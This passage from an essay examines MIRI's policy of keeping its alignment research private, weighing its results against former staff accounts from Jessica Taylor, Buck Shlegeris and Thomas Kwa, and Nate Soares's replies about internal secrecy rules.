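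Duplicating research can be useful. Another commenter described how NASA sometimes has three teams write the same software independently, so that a mistake by one is unlikely to appear in the other two. Separate alignment teams might catch each other's errors in the same way. But NASA's method works because the finished systems run side by side and outvote a faulty one. A team that keeps its research private is still independent, but outsiders can't compare its results with those of other teams.

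Ben Pace, who defended the policy in the same discussion, thought it was "a very bad strategy" for outreach and for building the field. He accepted it because MIRI had decided to focus on research progress for the next few years. His defence depends heavily on whether the research went faster.

Philosophers could still read and criticise the work that MIRI made public. In 2019 two of them published analyses of functional decision theory. Larks thought their objections were mostly mistaken, but the analyses convinced him that MIRI's researchers had misunderstood some of the academic work they criticised. He suspected that secrecy had made their isolation from academia worse. MIRI replied that a leading philosophy journal had recently accepted one of its papers on decision theory.

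### Results after 2018

MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* reported "less concrete progress than we expected" on the new research directions, and MIRI scaled them back. In its strategy update the same month, MIRI said its research leaders were spending much of their time looking for more promising paths. Soares called the project largely a failure at that time.

MIRI had forecast faster research, so the outcome counts somewhat against the policy, but it does not show that secrecy slowed the work. MIRI was looking for an alternative to gradient descent, and an attempt that ambitious was likely to fail whether or not outsiders could read about it. MIRI had also kept the new projects private since they began in 2017, well before it made nondisclosure the default for most of its research, so there was no open period for comparison. The pandemic also led MIRI to move most of its operations to rural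 areas in March 2020, although it was largely happy with the new arrangements. To blame secrecy, a critic would need some evidence that outsiders would have spotted a mistake or supplied a missing idea, and nobody outside can look for that evidence without the technical details.

People also disagreed about how far to trust MIRI's account of its own progress. When MIRI reported slower progress than expected in 2019, Larks gave this little weight because he thought organisations' reports about themselves mostly reflected their optimism or keenness to sell. MIRI's supporter found a disappointing report more believable than a glowing one would have been. That seems right, but even an honest report of failure doesn't tell other researchers what to avoid. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* complains that for some research areas "nobody really knows" what MIRI tried, what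 failed and why.

Soares's solution to the problem of how an agent can trust its successors should have been easier to assess. In 2019 a MIRI supporter cited it as a sign that the closed research was producing the same kind of progress as before, but acknowledged that Soares had not yet published it. The result was not on MIRI's list of the most interesting research it had written up in 2020, and Soares seems never to have published it.

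Danger is an unlikely reason for the result going unpublished, since MIRI had promised a paper. In the announcement, Soares had given the more ordinary reason that he was not putting much time into writing papers. Outsiders can't easily distinguish a result that nobody had time to write up from one that is too dangerous to release or one that turned out to be wrong.

A reader of MIRI's 2025 fundraising appeal asked about its withheld projects and requested a list of its outputs and budgets for the past several years. An employee answered that MIRI published no such list because it wanted to be free to try many unusual things, each with a small chance of success, without justifying every one. The employee added that MIRI looked for donors who were content with that, and that fear of speeding up AI was not the reason for the missing list. The reader replied that other organisations with equally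 varied projects still had to answer such questions.

The employee personally considered agent foundations "a slam dunk at the time", because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. The employee thought an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. The employee also thought MIRI's staff were good at estimating their projects' chances of success, but gave no figures that readers could check.

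A researcher whom MIRI had once supported was less favourable, saying that MIRI had made important progress in agent foundations but had missed an opportunity to do much more. The reasons included poor organisation, something of an echo chamber and too little engagement with earlier research. The researcher did not mention secrecy, which could have made the isolation worse, though some of these problems may have existed before the policy. The researcher added that when MIRI in effect declared defeat, many people concluded that any approach resembling agent foundations was doomed. Outsiders who had not seen the work that failed could not easily judge whether that conclusion was justified.

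MIRI's record is also a limited guide to what donors would be paying for, because MIRI now puts policy and communications ahead of research. The employee admitted that past projects would not help outsiders much in judging future ones, because MIRI intended to try things unlike anything it had done.

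## What people who worked at MIRI reported

MIRI expected secrecy to speed up its research partly because its researchers said they thought better in private. In its 2018 announcement, MIRI said that many of them flinched away from ideas when they had not had time to think through how those ideas might affect capabilities. Soares had noticed this in himself.

MIRI set up rooms and retreats where everyone understood that nothing would leave the group unless all of them wanted it released and it then went through a slow, tiresome approval process. People who used them said they could think more freely there, and that their brainstorming went further and ranged more widely.

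People can report whether they feel inhibited more reliably than they can judge the quality of the ideas they have when uninhibited, and MIRI gave no measurements of that quality or anything else. It did not say how many researchers had tried the closed rooms, how many had noticed no difference, or which results came from work done there. A retreat also takes people away from their ordinary work, so part of the benefit may have had nothing to do with confidentiality. MIRI also had some reason to pick encouraging reports, because the same announcement invited software engineers to apply for jobs.

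Working in private relieved a fear that MIRI had encouraged. Soares wrote that MIRI tried to promote a "conservative security mindset" among its staff. Researchers without this fear would presumably have benefited less from privacy. The reports are therefore better evidence that privacy helps people who worry about their ideas than that the worry was justified.

### Jessica Taylor's account of 2017

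Jessica Taylor, who had helped Garrabrant find the core of logical induction, worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 and had a much worse experience of its secrecy. She described it on LessWrong in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (Taylor, 2021). CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, has close ties to MIRI and ran workshops on reasoning and self-improvement.

Taylor enjoyed MIRI at first and did some of her best research there. By her account, things changed in 2017, when leaders at both organisations came to expect AGI sooner. MIRI "became very secretive about research", and she learned almost nothing about the secret projects many of her colleagues were working on. MIRI started keeping its new research directions private that year. Soares did not announce the general policy until November 2018, after Taylor had left, so her account is not evidence of how that policy worked.

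Taylor reported that MIRI told its researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, because anyone on a secret project might then have to admit it. Researchers were supposed to discuss their projects with an executive, who could connect people doing similar work. She later identified the executive as Soares.

Taylor was also discouraged from writing a blog post estimating when people would develop AI. The argument was that a real conversation about this among rationalists, the community around LessWrong, would make AI arrive sooner and so make it more dangerous. After leaving MIRI, she published similar forecasting work and invited readers to judge the danger for themselves. A forecast doesn't explain how to build anything, though a prediction that AGI is close might draw money and talent into the race. That concern hardly applies to Taylor's post, since she expected AGI later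 than MIRI's leaders did.

Taylor described a different kind of secret in a second post that December, *Occupational Infohazards* (Taylor, 2021). An infohazard is true information whose spread could cause harm. MIRI's leaders were studying mathematical models of agents that extort one another and commit themselves in advance to a course of action. In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers speed towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash. An extortionist gains in the same way by making a threat it cannot take back.

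According to Taylor, MIRI kept some of this mathematics secret to avoid harms that it mostly did not specify. She connected the decision with Yudkowsky's strong reaction to "Roko's basilisk", a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who foresaw it but did not help create it. If MIRI feared that people or machines would learn to make better threats, showing that the mathematics is useless for building AI would not address that fear. But without a description of the harm, outsiders could not weigh it against the benefits of publication, such as learning to resist threats.

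Taylor's broader complaint was that nobody could check whether the secrecy was necessary. By her account, MIRI used extraordinary claims about its importance to justify asking a lot of its employees and donors. It then withheld information they could have used to evaluate those claims, saying it was dangerous, and also withheld what they would have needed to judge the danger. She wrote that its leaders were in effect asking people to submit to their personal authority. Larks had run into the same problem as a donor, and if Taylor is right, MIRI's employees faced it too.

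Secret knowledge can sometimes be tested without revealing it. Taylor gave the example of fifteenth- and sixteenth-century mathematicians who kept their methods secret and used them to win mathematical duels. She wrote that MIRI's leaders did not use their supposed knowledge to win bets or persuade people who disagreed with them. A duel would be a poor test of deconfusion, which MIRI admitted was hard to demonstrate, but a fairer test of anyone who claimed to know how to build AGI.

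Taylor recalled Soares telling her that the pieces needed to make AGI were probably already out there and that someone just had to put them together. He would not tell her how, saying that would be dangerous, but he encouraged her to work out a design herself and said it was within her abilities. Taylor, who had studied machine learning at Stanford and had a master's degree from there, considered this a "completely ridiculous expectation". She came to believe that she was being asked to pretend to have dangerous knowledge in order to join an inner circle.

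Soares replied that he had not meant that the tools for AGI probably already existed, and that he had not expected either of them to produce a workable design. Taylor added his denial to her post but maintained that her interpretation had been reasonable at the time. Some readers thought he had been asking her, as an exercise, to sketch a design that was bound to fail and use it to guide her research. Taylor answered that such a sketch would not be evidence that the pieces were already available. Soares may well have meant an exercise that Taylor took as a claim, and his refusal to give details would have made the misunderstanding harder to clear up.

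Taylor claimed that MIRI's leaders gave the impression of having dangerous knowledge, and that she never saw evidence they had it. If so, that would be a reason to doubt their judgement about secrecy in general, but only weak evidence about whether any particular theorem needed hiding. She did not argue that results such as logical induction were too far from engineering to need it.

### How reliable the recollections are

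Soares replied to the October post that he thought Taylor was "truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalls them", but he felt misunderstood in several places. For example, Taylor had written that he often spoke of a plan to save the world in which an AI designs nanotechnology and people use it to create a digital copy of a human mind. Soares said this was his best concrete idea at the time and that he wasn't very confident in it. He added that when he said "we" must do such things, he meant humanity, not MIRI. He remembered regular miscommunications of this kind before Taylor left.

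He was more critical in December, when he wrote in *Experimental Two-Axis Voting*, the discussion under Taylor's second post, that many of her claims were "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted". He responded only to passages that cited him, and he was not entirely sure he had identified the right conversations. Taylor replied that the events were years old and that nobody's memory is perfect. She said she could have asked more questions at the time, but that doing so had felt difficult in such a stressful environment. She also recalled hearing about one disputed policy from leadership at a meeting, but acknowledged that not everyone remembered it.

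Her two posts describe the rule about colleagues slightly differently. In October she wrote that researchers were not to ask what others were working on, and in December that they were not to talk to each other about research. A ban on talking would be far more damaging to a research institute than a ban on asking, which still lets people volunteer information about work that isn't secret. The October wording is safer to rely on because it fits the reason she gave for the rule, which was to spare people from admitting that they had a secret project.

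Neither Taylor nor Soares was neutral. Soares had been Taylor's boss and was defending the organisation he ran. Taylor said she had been a "dissident" during 2017 and had tried to gather people into a splinter group. She also said her second post was more lawyerly because she wanted to protect a friend from blame. Someone who had spent six years at CFAR and then MIRI reported a very different experience, but added that this did not make Taylor's account false.

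Taylor believed that MIRI's secrecy contributed to a psychotic break she had in October 2017. In a comment on *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander instead blamed a social circle outside MIRI. Taylor disputed this.

Taylor's account is more reliable about the rules she had to follow than about other people's motives or research she never saw, particularly since MIRI confirmed in its own announcements that it had private projects in 2017. She wrote in the December discussion that she did not believe MIRI's private research was as good as its earlier public work, but acknowledged that disillusionment might be leading her to exaggerate the change.

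### Secrecy between colleagues

Readers of the October post argued about whether it made sense for MIRI's researchers to keep secrets from each other. One commenter called this internal secrecy nuts. The commenter thought a clever idea about how to build AGI should stay off the public internet, where it might inspire someone who didn't appreciate how hard alignment is, but that people who worked at MIRI presumably did appreciate it. The commenter argued that to gain an edge over the rest of the world, they had to be as productive as possible, which meant talking to each other without asking someone in authority for permission.

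Another commenter defended need-to-know rules as standard practice. Armies, intelligence agencies and computer-security teams restrict information even among people they trust, because anyone might let a secret slip. If each person who knows a secret has an independent 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 8% with four people and 33% with twenty. The first commenter accepted the explanation and admitted they had not thought much about how organisations work.

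Taylor replied that the rule at MIRI protected almost nothing. A researcher who asked could learn only which colleagues were working on something secret, and nobody could extract an insight about AI from that. She would have let people say that they had a secret project without saying which one. She thought the actual rule was so clearly worse that she suspected another motive, such as controlling people by isolating them.

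Taylor's alternative looks better. A commenter familiar with classified work noted that some government projects are so secret that staff cannot admit they exist, but MIRI had already told the public in 2017 that it was exploring new research in private. Her suspicion about motives is harder to support, because people often write clumsy rules in a hurry. One reader had the impression that many researchers liked the blanket silence because they didn't have to keep track of what they were allowed to say. Taylor replied that the rule was compulsory.

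A reader who had done classified work for an American company believed that employees there had a reason not to report mental health problems, because they risked losing their security clearance if they did. At MIRI, Taylor could think of only one good example of the leaders looking after her mental health in connection with the secrecy, when they referred her to Anna Salamon, who ran CFAR, for advice on how to keep secrets. Taylor did not take up the offer because she did not trust Salamon to put her interests ahead of political loyalties.

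According to MIRI's explanation of its 2018 policy, researchers were supposed to share insights internally first and worry about the dangers only before distributing them more widely. This conflicts with the rule that Taylor described. MIRI may have relaxed its internal rules after 2017. Both accounts could also be accurate if people spoke freely within each closed group but much less freely between groups.

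### An employee under the announced policy

In November 2019, while still working under the policy, Buck Shlegeris invited questions in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good. He spent about half his time on recruitment and outreach and most of the rest on nondisclosed research, which he described only as thinking about various kinds of mathematics and writing related programs.

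Shlegeris warned readers that he could not answer many questions because the work was not public, but he told them to ask anyway and let him decide what he could say. He said he would give his own opinions and generally would not show his answers to anyone else at MIRI first. Staff evidently had some freedom to speak in public by then, even though MIRI kept most of its results private. But as a recruiter he had reasons to present MIRI well, and readers could not check what he said about it against the research he was doing there.

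He also asked how anyone should work in a field where at least half the "experts" will think their research direction is misguided. Secrecy makes this problem worse, because when the research is public, those experts can at least explain what they think is wrong with it.

### Thomas Kwa's project

Thomas Kwa described in more detail how confidentiality affected one piece of research. He worked with MIRI from September 2022 to September 2023, full time until March, on a small team that Soares loosely mentored. He and several teammates discussed the experience in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), a dialogue on LessWrong.

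The project team began with the "sharp left turn", Soares's name for a feared point at which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas while its alignment does not. They asked how various alignment proposals would fail at that point, and later studied idealised forms of goal-directed thinking. Although the project was not classic agent foundations, this work had the same aim of deconfusion as MIRI's earlier theory. One team member, Jeremy Gillen, said that while trying to model an agent that plans ahead, they had accidentally come across some of the problems behind logical induction, which gave him more respect for that work.

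Kwa was "pretty underwhelmed" with what the team produced. They would take up a problem, find after days or months that it was intractable or irrelevant, and drop it. They spoke to Soares for about four hours a day, but only one week in six. Soares did not tell them most of his detailed ideas about how AI systems think, because he considered those ideas close to capabilities insights. Kwa thought full access to them would probably have improved the project's chances, though he was not sure.

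As Kwa understood the arrangement, the team could share its own ideas as it chose but needed Soares's approval to share his. The team's ideas and his were hard to separate, because the point of the project was to learn Soares's way of thinking. Before telling an outsider anything, the team would have had to trace which ideas it came from and who had thought of them. Kwa said this strongly discouraged them from sharing at all.

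Soares remembered different terms. He said he had made the agreement with Vivek Hebbar, one of the original team members, and that the others' confidentiality was a matter for Hebbar's judgement, not something they owed to Soares. He had tried to tell the whole team this, perhaps without success. If he failed, the team may have been more secretive than he required. That would still be a drawback of the arrangement, since people who are unsure whether they may speak often stay silent.

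The reasoning behind the secrecy was that Soares and Yudkowsky had a mindset useful for both alignment and capabilities. If the team talked to other alignment researchers, the mindset might spread through that community to OpenAI and speed up its work. Kwa later decided they had too little evidence for this and had been "overly cautious". Soares said he only thought it possible that some of his ideas would speed up capabilities, and that most ideas do not work.

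Kwa also gave an example of how silence had hurt him. Late in the project, the team spoke to someone called Buck, presumably Shlegeris, who pointed out so many problems with their research that Kwa would have left earlier if he had heard them sooner. The main problem was that the team's ideas did not differ enough from those of other computer scientists to make many easy discoveries likely. The argument over MIRI's earlier projects lacked this kind of evidence, as nobody could show that an outsider would have caught a mistake. Kwa's example comes from one conversation, and he was already frustrated with the project, but he could say what the criticism was and what he would have done about it.

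Besides secrecy, Kwa blamed the team's inexperience, Soares's unusual methods and poor communication between Soares and the team. He said that Soares became visibly distressed when he thought someone was mistaken, which made the team less willing to disagree with him. That reluctance made outside criticism more important. Even so, Kwa did not think the team would have done better without Soares, whose approach was the reason for the project.

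His teammates were less negative. Gillen found the confidentiality requirements "basically reasonable" and said he had learned more in six months than in any other part of his life, although he agreed that the project had failed to solve any part of alignment. Peter Barnett was disappointed with the results, but he thought the team had gained a view of the alignment problem that nobody could get just from reading MIRI's public work. If he is right, the team's reluctance to share kept something worth teaching from other researchers.

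Kwa suggested that a group like his should work in public until it starts producing impressive results, and only then go private. He argued that breakthroughs rarely come all at once, so the group would have time to change course. A reader of Taylor's October post had argued the opposite, that by the time a group knows it has a dangerous secret, it may be too late to start keeping secrets. Kwa's rule would still have suited his own team, which had no impressive results after a year and had gone months without criticism that could have helped it.
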